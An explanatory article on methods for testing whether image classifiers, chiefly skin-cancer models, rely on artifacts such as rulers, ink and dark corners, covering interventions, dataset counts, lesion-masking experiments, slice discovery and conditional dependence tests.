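# Testing whether an image classifier relies on a suspected artifact

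## What it means for a classifier to use an artifact

An image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, can reach the right answer by using an artifact, which is a visible or measurable feature of an image that lies outside what the classifier should judge. The best-known example is the ruler in photographs of skin cancer. Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a worrying mole to record its size, but they seldom do this for a harmless one. A collection of their photographs therefore contains more rulers beside cancers than beside benign moles, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer.

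The claim that a real model relied on rulers comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a three-page commentary by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues on two letters about automated diagnosis. Alex (2023) reprints the passage in *AI and the ruler*. The researchers had noted that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". Images with rulers were more often malignant in their data, so they concluded that the algorithm had inadvertently learned the connection. The passage gives no other evidence, such as a count of ruler images, scores, a comparison between equally suspicious lesions with and without rulers, or a photograph scored twice. Roberto Novoa, a co-author, gave The Daily Beast much the same account of the system, which he and his colleagues had trained on 129,000 images.

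Retellings have made the story more definite. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* says the network "was discovered to actually be looking for" a ruler. A version that Alex quotes credits the discovery to saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The original passage doesn't mention any such analysis.

Narla and colleagues may well have been right, but the pattern they describe would also appear in a model with no sensitivity to rulers. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs with a ruler, 80 of which show malignant lesions, and 100 without, 20 of which do. A perfect diagnostician who ignored the ruler would still call 80% of the lesions in the ruler photographs malignant and 20% of those in the others. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the ruler and leave the lesion alone,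 as others later did by pasting rulers into skin images.

### How training produces a shortcut

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which use a long series of arithmetic operations to compute a score, f(x), from the pixel values of an image, x. For a skin classifier, f(x) might run from 0 to 1, with higher values indicating "malignant" more strongly, and a clinic would order a biopsy when the score exceeded a chosen cut-off. Developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to bring the scores as close to the labels as it can, so nobody writes the rule that links pixels to score.

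A classifier's agreement with the labels does not determine which rule it uses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds. In the stock example they use, cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand, so a rule based on background colour does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow in the desert. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

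Background colour is a confounder here, meaning a feature that is statistically associated with the label for reasons outside the task, so a model could use it as a substitute. In skin images, some of those reasons are institutional. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, draws them as a causal graph. Each hospital's procedure for taking pictures leaves its own artifacts (dark corners, ink markings, rulers). The selection of hospitals that contribute to a dataset can then link those artifacts to particular diagnoses, even though the graph doesn't show them causing the disease.

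### Four claims that audits merge

Someone who reports that a model "uses rulers" may have evidence for any of four things:

- Co-occurrence: rulers appear more often in photographs of malignant lesions than in photographs of benign ones.
- Encoding: the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to the score, carries enough information to tell whether a ruler is present.
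- Reliance: adding or removing the ruler, with the rest of the photograph unchanged, moves the score.
- Harmful reliance: that movement causes wrong or unfair outputs where people actually use the model.

None of these guarantees the next. Co-occurrence is a property of a collection of photographs, and it exists before anyone trains a network on them. If the developers crop the borders off every image and remove the rulers in the process, the network receives no rulers, however strongly they correlated with malignancy in the originals. At most, someone could then use the network's representation to guess from the lesion's appearance whether the original photograph included a ruler.

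Even if a classifier encodes an artifact, its final score may not depend on it. Audits often begin with evidence that a separate model, trained to detect the artifact, can find it in the image, which is weaker still. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes researchers whose models learned to predict the year a medical image was taken. The researchers cautioned that a model that can learn to spot such a variable does not necessarily do so when trained for another goal, and that their result "merely establishes potential".

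A model can depend on a non-causal feature without harm. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The moon's phase affects both the brightness of the night and the tides, so a tide model built on peak brightness might do reasonably well even though brightness does not move the sea. Surgical ink on skin, however, can make a classifier less accurate on benign lesions. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) summarises an analysis in which standard ink markings raised a network's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly clears, so it gave more false alarms about cancer.

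The field's vocabulary does little to distinguish these claims. Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers to see why researchers called a correlation "spurious". The reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data in 126 papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 104, that it could do harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53. Some papers gave more than one reason, and only 12 used the causal definition that statisticians use. Calling a feature spurious therefore tells readers little about how the model uses it.

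The choice of measurement can also blur the difference between encoding an artifact and relying on it. Bissoto lists four ways to measure "bias reliance": performance on subgroups, performance on data from elsewhere, decodability of the bias from the network, and explanation methods. Decodability is evidence of encoding. Subgroup performance is harder to interpret. In his example, a skin classifier detected melanomas at an average rate of 0.7, but at only 0.53 among those with pen markings, which were more common with other diagnoses in the training data. Reliance on the ink would explain the drop, but the pen-marked melanomas could also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

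### Reliance as an average effect

Reliance has a direct numerical definition. Score an image with the artifact, score the same image without it, subtract, and average over many images:

R = E[ f(x with artifact) − f(x without artifact) ]

E is the average over the population of images that matters to the auditor, and everything in x except the artifact stays fixed. If scores run from 0 to 1, R = 0.10 means that the artifact alone raises the average score by 0.10.

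*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines essentially this quantity for any concept a person can name, such as a car in a street scene. It is the average treatment effect of a clinical trial, with images in place of patients. The paper's definition makes two conditions explicit. The value depends on the process that puts the concept into the image, so a ruler pasted into one corner and a ruler laid down by a photographer can give different values. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

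### Observing and intervening

The phrase "everything else fixed" separates R from the comparison behind the ruler story. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) writes P(y|x) for the probability of y among cases where one sees x, and P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y after someone sets x. In one of his examples, a shop wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records show how customers responded to past price rises, but those rises came with their own market conditions. The shop cannot answer the question from passive observation alone, however much data it has. It needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

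An observational test of the ruler compares photographs that contain one with photographs that don't, but these show different lesions on different patients. An intervention avoids this problem by comparing a photograph with a copy edited to add or remove the ruler. Intervening is easier for an auditor than for an epidemiologist because the model computes its score from the image in a known way, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. The main difficulty is making the edited image.

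Goyal and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. Each image contained a single red or green bar, and the mixture of colours varied between training datasets. They measured the difference in average score between red and green bars, and the effect of recolouring each bar. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the average scores differed by 0.21, but recolouring had an effect of 0.00.

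The 0.21 comes almost entirely from the data. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that identified orientation perfectly and ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20. The second column below shows the same calculation for the other mixtures, and the last two show measurements by Goyal and colleagues.

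| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | Difference expected from a colour-blind network | Difference observed | Effect of recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

In every row, the observed difference is close to what a network that does not use colour would produce, even though three of the four networks depended heavily on colour. An auditor who saw only the third column could not tell which network did not depend on it.

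### What the average can hide

R can be zero in a model that reacts strongly to the artifact. Suppose a ruler raises the score by 0.3 in half the photographs, say those of small moles, and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest. The effects cancel, but the ruler could still determine the diagnosis of many patients. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for predictive models in general. When features interact, a curve of the average response can obscure how differently individual cases respond, so they proposed drawing a separate curve for each case.

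*CEBaB* (2022), a paper on language models, defines both an average effect and an individual effect, which is the change in output for one input when the concept changes and all the other circumstances behind that input stay the same. The individual effect can also be measured for artifacts. An auditor can report the spread of these individual effects, or their average size ignoring sign. Almost any edit shifts a score a little, and these small shifts don't cancel when signs are ignored. The auditor therefore needs to compare the average size with the one produced by a control edit of similar size that adds or removes something irrelevant.

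### Why a predictive feature may go unused

Goyal and colleagues also trained a network on images of bars, where 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Given enough training data, its predictions did not change when the researchers recoloured the bars, so it was not using colour even though colour was a good clue. This was partly because orientation alone was enough to classify every bar. The researchers found something similar when they pasted an object into photographs of places. Classifiers tended not to use the object unless the two kinds of place were hard to tell apart, so the researchers chose bathrooms and showers for their experiment.

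Whether a classifier uses a feature depends on more than how well the feature predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. To test the two against each other, they used images of a circle and a square placed at random. The colour of each shape was a clue to the label, and they controlled how often each clue was right and how many pixels each shape covered. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, then tested it on combinations of the two clues, including some in which the circle and square indicated different labels, and compared its decisions with those of the statistically best classifier.

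When both clues were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times the square's size, the network gave it more weight than the best classifier would, even if the circle was less reliable than the square.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simplified network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. By that formula, a feature that is right 80% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time once it is about one and a half times as available. Availability made no difference in a purely linear network.

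Photographs gave similar results. In a set of bird pictures with artificial backgrounds, the bird predicted the label 99% of the time in every version. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved the network's accuracy on birds shown against the wrong scenery. A ruler's availability should likewise depend on how much of the frame it fills. Two skin classifiers trained on the same patients with the same rulers could rely on the ruler to very different degrees if one was trained on wide shots and the other on close crops that show only a sliver of it.

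## Evidence from the dataset: co-occurrence, detectability and hidden-object experiments

The simplest check on a suspected artifact is to mark the images that contain it by hand and compare their diagnoses with those of the other images, which requires no model. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) reports this check for 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public archive is used in much of the research on automated skin diagnosis. Rulers appeared in 211 of the benign images and 287 of the malignant ones. Frames, a category that includes dark borders and darkened corners, appeared in 57 benign images and 251 malignant ones.

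An auditor can use these counts to calculate how accurate a classifier would be if it relied only on the artifact. A classifier that labeled every ruler image malignant and every other image benign would be right 54% of the time on this sample, compared with 50% for guessing. The same rule applied to frames would be right 60% of the time.

The counts don't show why an artifact is associated with a diagnosis. Mikołajczyk and colleagues used images from ISIC's 2019 and 2020 collections. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that melanomas make up 17.8% of the 2019 images but only 1.8% of the 2020 images. If the 2019 cameras produced more dark frames, frames would be associated with malignancy in the combined dataset even if they weren't within either year.

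Totals that aren't split by diagnosis are even less useful. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports darkened borders in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in the 2019 collection, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. An auditor can learn from these totals how many images an artifact could affect, but not whether it appears more often with one label.

### Seven artifacts and their correlations

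*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) gives the most systematic count of artifacts. It covers seven types, marked by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and in 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The paper also trains a separate network to detect each type, once on whole images and once with 90% of the pixels covered.

The table gives their ISIC results; the correlations come from Bissoto and colleagues' workshop slides. A correlation of 0 means no association with the diagnosis, and a positive one means the artifact is more common in malignant images. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with the artifact than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

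| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy | Detector AUC, whole image | Detector AUC, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.956 | 0.807 |
| Hair | −0.08 | 0.940 | 0.793 |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 0.934 | 0.796 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 0.853 | 0.713 |
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.978 | 0.814 |
| Coloured patches | −0.13 | 0.982 | 0.979 |

Networks can detect all seven artifacts, but none is strongly associated with the diagnosis. The association for rulers is 0.10, close to the 0.09 calculated from the counts by Mikołajczyk and colleagues. Their counts give 0.27 for frames, far above the 0.08 for dark corners. The association for ink changes sign between collections. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) used classifiers to label the artifacts in the larger 2019 collection for *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, and ink was slightly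 more common with malignant lesions there. An auditor therefore has to count artifacts in the images used to train the suspect model, not in a similar set.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila had expected stronger correlations and suggested two explanations for the weak ones. A network might add up many weak clues, or it might rely on differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see and so can't annotate. They thought the second explanation more likely.

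They also tested stronger correlations between artifacts and diagnosis by dividing the images into "trap sets", in which most artifacts went with one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite diagnosis in the test images. The ruler's correlation with malignancy in the training images rose to 0.41. A network trained on these images scored an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test, close to guessing, but 0.785 on the Atlas. So a network does learn to use artifacts when they predict the label well enough. The trap sets don't show whether this also happens at a correlation of 0.10.

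### Diagnosing a lesion that is not there

A year earlier, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, had approached the problem from the opposite side, by hiding the lesion and keeping the artifacts. They made three altered versions of each image:

- They painted the lesion black, which left its outline.
- They covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but left a clue to its size.
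- They enlarged every small rectangle to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image.

For each version, they trained a new network and tested it on images altered in the same way. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data.

In the 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the surroundings removed as well. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the corresponding pixel of the average training image, so all the images had the same background. Both sets of AUCs for the ISIC images appear below.

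| Lesion area | Original surroundings (2019) | Averaged surroundings (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion black, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle of about 70% or more | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest rectangle in place, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711. It scored almost the same, 0.715, when the researchers trained it on ISIC images and tested it on the Atlas. Entirely black images gave 0.50, which is chance level. The 2019 paper compares these scores with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, but the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is only rough.

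Bissoto and colleagues wrote that the result "strongly suggests spurious correlations guiding the models". For the networks in the experiment, this is almost guaranteed, because the lesion was missing from their training images and training could only fit what remained. A network trained on whole images can also use the lesion and may use little or nothing from the surroundings, just as the networks of Goyal and colleagues did not use the colour of a bar when its orientation was enough. The 0.711 and the 0.863 come from networks with different weights, so comparing them does not measure how either network would respond if someone removed a ruler.

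The experiment establishes that the covered images carry information about the label. It could also miss an artifact that matters, because ink, hair and rulers often lie across the lesion and the rectangle hides them too. Even if the covered images had given an AUC of 0.5, a network trained on whole images could still have relied on ink drawn over the mole.

Changing the test images for a trained network gives more direct evidence. In 2022 Bissoto and colleagues tested networks trained on a strong version of the trap sets. These networks scored only 0.58 on the trap test, but the same networks scored above 0.72 when the researchers replaced everything outside the lesion in the test images with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. The networks had learned a good deal about lesions, but the artifacts in the original test images had been lowering their scores.

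### The Modena reply

Bolelli and colleagues, at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, challenged the 2019 result by hiding features of the lesion one at a time. They followed the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), but left out evolution because it needs follow-up photographs. They mirrored one quarter of the lesion to make it symmetrical, drew a thick black line over its border, converted the image to greyscale or reduced it to a silhouette, and rescaled the images so that every lesion filled 80% of the frame.

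They trained two kinds of network afresh on each version, using 46,379 images from the combined 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections. They tested them on 10,426 other ISIC images and on 25,849 from Modena's university hospital, where rulers (7%) and ink (1.9%) are rare and patches absent. These are the AUCs for one of the networks, EfficientNet-B3:

| Version of the images | ISIC test | Modena hospital |
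|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Asymmetry removed | 0.945 | 0.769 |
| Border covered | 0.961 | 0.790 |
| Greyscale | 0.956 | 0.767 |
| Silhouette only | 0.802 | 0.703 |
| Lesions at equal size | 0.972 | 0.810 |

Bolelli and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that networks learn the features dermatologists use, and that when one is missing the others are enough. They attribute the 2019 result to lesion size. A larger lesion needs a larger rectangle, and lesions that fill more of the image are more often malignant. To show this, they used the share of the image that the lesion covers as a melanoma score, without a network. This score reached an AUC of 0.722 on the ISIC test images, and 0.622 when they enlarged the rectangles to at least 70% of the image. They conclude that their experiments do not support published claims of bias.

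The point about size is fair, because the 2019 paper had treated the largest rectangle as leaving no medically relevant information. But size doesn't explain the whole result. The right-hand column of the earlier table comes from the same images as the 2019 experiment. With averaged surroundings, the largest rectangle leaves a network little except the position and size of the box, and that network scored 0.598, against 0.711 with the original surroundings. More than half of the margin over guessing came from the surroundings, though some of that could be due to healthy skin rather than artifacts.

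Experiments that hide the lesion's features provide weaker evidence against bias. Drawing a black line around the lesion or converting the image to greyscale leaves most rulers in place, so a network that relied on either rulers or the lesion's texture would keep its high score. Bolelli and colleagues concede that the scores alone can't distinguish biases from medically important features. They use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions of an image, as further evidence, but add that interpreting its maps can be subjective.

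The equal-size images come closest to supporting their case. They usually crop out much of the surroundings, and the AUC barely changed. This shows that a network can do without the surroundings. Concluding that the original network did not use them would repeat the 2019 mistake in reverse, because the network trained on the crops is again a different one.

The fall from 0.967 to 0.798 at the hospital doesn't show whether the network relied on artifacts either. Performance could have fallen because the usual artifacts were missing or because the cameras and patients were unfamiliar. Bolelli and colleagues accept that they "cannot conclude" that the ISIC data are free of bias. They are right in their narrower claim that the 2019 experiment was insufficient to prove bias. The retraining supports that claim more strongly than lesion size does.

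### Utility and detectability

An artifact can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a network can find it in the image. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, measure both, so that auditors can decide which attributes of a dataset to investigate first. Their measure of an attribute's utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

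H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so MI is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the sample by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, where half the lesions are malignant, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a ruler removes about 0.006 bits, and knowing whether there is a frame removes about 0.056. (Pavlak and colleagues also normalise the values and correct them for chance.)

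For detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image and collect its predictions, Â, on images held out from its training. They then calculate how much the prediction has in common with the true attribute among images with the same label:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

The images are restricted to those with the same label because a detector can guess from the look of the lesion that there is a ruler. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving the images untouched and assigning them labels for an imaginary artifact, chosen so that the labels correlated with malignancy. When the correlation was reasonably strong, the detectors predicted these labels well above chance, but the confidence intervals for CMI all included zero.

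The correction reduced the test's sensitivity to real artifacts only slightly. The corrected test still detected faint random noise added to images at a strength where the detector's own AUC was only 0.71.

However, other features can still vary with the artifact even when malignancy is the same. If doctors mostly place rulers beside large moles, a detector could predict from a mole's size whether a ruler was there, even among benign lesions. CMI would then be above zero even if every ruler had been cropped out of the images.

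Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the two measures predict reliance by planting artifacts in HAM10000, a public collection of skin images, and training malignancy classifiers on the modified dataset. They tested each classifier on images with the same pattern of artifacts as in training, and again on a worst case in which every benign image had the artifact and no malignant image did. With heavy image compression as the artifact, the worst-case AUC fell below 0.5 as utility rose. Out of 36 combinations of artifact and utility, the detectability test missed four, all with mild compression that hardly affected the classifiers. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to harm performance more, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

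They then ranked the attributes already in HAM10000. The source of the image came first, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. The source's high rank fits what Bissoto, Valle and Avila suspected, that differences in how clinics take pictures matter more than the objects people notice in them.

A high rank is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the artifact. In the bar images, colour had high utility and was plainly visible, but the network of Goyal and colleagues ignored it. Pavlak and colleagues train their own detectors, so their ranking would be the same for every model trained on the data. To learn about one model, an auditor needs at least its predictions. The auditor can then test, for example, whether those predictions still vary with the artifact among images with the same true label.

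### Looking for what the errors share

All these methods need a suspect to begin with. Slice discovery works from the audited model's mistakes instead, looking for a "slice", a group of similar images on which the model does unusually badly. Domino, a widely used algorithm, converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. It then clusters the images by embedding, true label and prediction together. A person looks through a cluster and says what its images have in common. (Other methods cluster attribution maps in place of the images.)

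In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this last step right. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and showed slices of its results to 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning. Some slices came from Domino, some from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors. For each slice, the students described a kind of image they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

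The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and almost half of those (66) were wrong. The error rate was 27% for Domino's slices, 51% for PlaneSpot's and 65% for the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

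Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this follows from how the algorithms choose images. Suppose a network recognises 95% of giraffes behind fences. An algorithm that searches for errors may still collect twenty of the missed ones, and anyone who looks at them will conclude that fences are the problem. Three students described each slice, and they often disagreed. For 75% of the algorithms' slices, at least one student named a different group from the others.

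Later work has mostly tested the algorithms on planted failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a method that beats Domino on dcbench, a benchmark of 886 settings with known slices. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang (2025) objects that existing benchmarks mainly use whole-image classification and simplified spurious correlations.

A test on medical images gave less impressive results. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained classifiers to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They arranged the training data so that tubes and other devices correlated with healthy lungs at 0.7. Domino's approach, clustering by image alone, produced slices in which 57% of the top ten images belonged to the planted failure, compared with 47% of all misclassified images. Adding the scan's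 metadata raised the result to 64%, and words such as "tube" and "line" stood out in the radiology reports for the slices.

Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because in each run the researchers allowed up to five slices and reported the one that best matched the planted failure. An auditor who doesn't already know the failure can't choose that way. When the researchers planted wrong labels instead of a correlation, clustering by image did no better than taking all the errors together (both 67%).

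Even a correctly described slice doesn't show why the model fails. The X-rays with tubes may be harder to read for other reasons, as with the pen-marked melanomas in Bissoto's example. Slice discovery can also miss a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. If 95 of 100 ruler photographs in the test set show cancers, a model that classifies all 100 as malignant makes only five mistakes, which may be too few to form a slice.

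## Statistical tests on a model's predictions

An auditor who has a trained model's scores can compare photographs with and without rulers, but any difference mostly reflects the lesions' diagnoses. The auditor can make a fairer comparison by looking only at malignant lesions, or only at benign ones, and checking whether photographs with rulers still score higher.

This is a conditional dependence test. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data may contradict, is that the artifact X and the prediction Ŷ are independent among images with the same label Y:

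X ⊥ Ŷ | Y

For each image, the auditor needs the label, the classifier's score, and whether (or how strongly) the image shows the artifact. The auditor doesn't need to access the network's weights or edit any images, so the test also works for features that nobody could edit cleanly, such as the asymmetry of a mole.

### Training as a causal graph

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, argue for treating a remaining association as evidence that the classifier uses a feature X. They draw training and prediction as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Arrows run from the label to X, to all the other features of the image, and to the training set. The training set determines the weights, and the weights and the other features determine the prediction. The question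 is whether there is also an arrow from X to the prediction.

They answer it using Reichenbach's common cause principle: if two things are statistically dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction can't cause the ruler, because the network computes it after the photograph exists. In the graph, their only common cause is the label. So if the ruler and the prediction are still dependent among images with the same label, the ruler must be influencing the prediction.

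One experiment used 10,000 noisy images of a box or a cross. The network had a single filter of three by two pixels, so it could learn only one small pattern, and its weights showed which one. Seven such patterns appeared in every box and in no cross. Across all the images, each of the seven explained more than 97.5% of the variance in the network's output, so correlation could not identify the learned pattern. Within each class, only the learned pattern was still significantly associated with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.384 to 0.980.

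The example suits the method unusually well because its images of a box differ only in their noise, which the researchers drew separately for each pixel. Photographs of melanomas differ in size, colour, thickness, camera and patient, and many of these differences are correlated.

### From an association to a verdict

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, applied the method to skin classifiers. Their simplest test is partial correlation with shuffling:

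1. Subtract from each image's feature value the average for its label, and do the same with the scores.
2. Calculate R², the share of the variance in the remaining scores that a straight-line relationship with the remaining feature values explains.
3. Shuffle the values a thousand times and recalculate R² each time, to see how large it gets by chance.
4. Flag the feature if the real R² is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones.

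This detects only straight-line relationships, so they added two tests that can detect other kinds. The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks, in effect, whether images with similar feature values also have similar scores. Because HSIC compares every image with every other, they ran it on random samples of 1,000 images. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests flagged it.

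A flag doesn't show how large an effect is. With 10,000 images, partial correlation will flag a feature that explains as little as 0.07% of the variance in the scores. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, similarly criticize the method's yes-or-no answers.

### What the tests flagged in 23 skin classifiers

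Of the 23 classifiers, fifteen were variants of one published design, nine for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other eight were the outputs of a single ensemble, one for each diagnosis it could give. Because the classifiers within each group were related, agreement among 22 of the 23 was much weaker evidence than 22 independent confirmations would be.

To check the method, Reimers and colleagues included four features that should carry almost no useful information, which they call "placebo" features in their workshop slides. These were the lesion's angle in the frame, its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis, the image's number in the ISIC archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. The table shows how many classifiers each test flagged, based on the paper's detailed results.

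| Feature | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | At least two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four placebo features (of 92) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Coloured patches (of 23) | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Age (of 23) | 20 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Skin colour (of 23) | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Sex (of 23) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Lesion asymmetry (of 23) | 9 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

At a 1% threshold, about one false flag in 92 tests would be normal, but HSIC produced 12. This may be because subtracting averages removes only part of the label's influence. For example, a melanoma classifier may score nearly all benign lesions close to 0 and spread the melanomas over the whole range. If a placebo feature also varies more among melanomas, large deviations in the feature will coincide with large deviations in the score, even if neither predicts the other within either diagnosis. The vote removed most of these flags.

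The result for coloured patches, which are stickers beside the mole, looks like the clearest finding of the study, but the researchers ran that test on the first 10,000 images in the archive, over 9,000 of which came from SONIC, a study of moles in children. According to the supplement by Reimers and colleagues, every image with a patch shows a benign mole from SONIC. Among benign lesions, a patch therefore also indicates a young patient and SONIC's way of taking pictures. A network that gave children's moles low melanoma scores because of how the moles look could fail the test without reacting to the stickers. Repeating the test on SONIC images alone would remove much of this ambiguity.

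Age is harder to interpret because the networks receive only the photograph. The researchers suggest that age shows in features such as body hair, but older people's lesions may also look different even when the diagnosis is the same. The researchers measured skin colour from the ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, and lighting and camera settings also affect that measurement.

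The same doubts apply to the reassuring results. All nine melanoma classifiers appeared to use asymmetry, a sign that dermatologists look for, and none of the six keratosis classifiers did. A year earlier, Reimers, Runge and Denzler had tested a similar feature on a classifier of the same design and found that feature relevant to keratosis (p = 0.022) but not to melanoma (p = 0.632). The earlier experiment used different images, a different test and a 5% threshold. At the later study's 1% threshold, neither result would have been significant.

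### A flag on something the network cannot see

Reimers and colleagues report that the vote flagged placebo features in only 2 of 92 cases, and they conclude that flags on other features are meaningful. In both cases, the placebo feature was the image's number in the archive. All three tests flagged it for the ensemble's melanoma score, and two flagged it for the ensemble's score for ordinary moles.

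Renumbering the archive's images would not change any score, because the number isn't in the pixels, so the network does not rely on the number at all. But images from the same source receive consecutive numbers, and sources differ in cameras, patients and procedures, which do affect how the images look. The network may respond to any of these differences. The tests probably detected a real association between number and score, but it was a mistake to infer that the network used the number.

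The paper's results table contains a third case, which is in the slides but not in the text. Two tests flagged symmetry about a random axis for the ensemble's vascular lesion score. A round lesion is symmetrical about any axis through its centre, so this placebo partly measures roundness. For the same score, both tests also flagged the study's border feature, which measures roundness by comparing a lesion's area with its perimeter.

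The low count of false flags is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The tests never flagged a lesion's angle in the frame by vote, but that angle has little connection with anything else in the picture. Artifacts that worry auditors are usually connected with other things in the picture, because photographers had reasons to include them.

### Thick lesions, thin lesions and rulers

Suppose half the malignant lesions in a dataset are thick and half are thin. A network gives every thick lesion a score of 0.9 and every thin one 0.6, and rulers don't affect its scores. Doctors put a ruler beside 80% of the thick lesions and 20% of the thin ones.

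| Malignant lesions | Share with a ruler | Mean score with a ruler | Mean score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Thin | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All | 50% | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Of every 50 images with a ruler, 40 show thick lesions, which score 0.9, and 10 show thin ones, which score 0.6, so their mean score is 0.84. The proportions are reversed in the images without a ruler, so their mean is 0.66. All these lesions have the same label, yet images with a ruler score 0.18 higher on average, and the presence of a ruler accounts for 36% of the variance in scores. Pasting a ruler into any of these images would not change its score.

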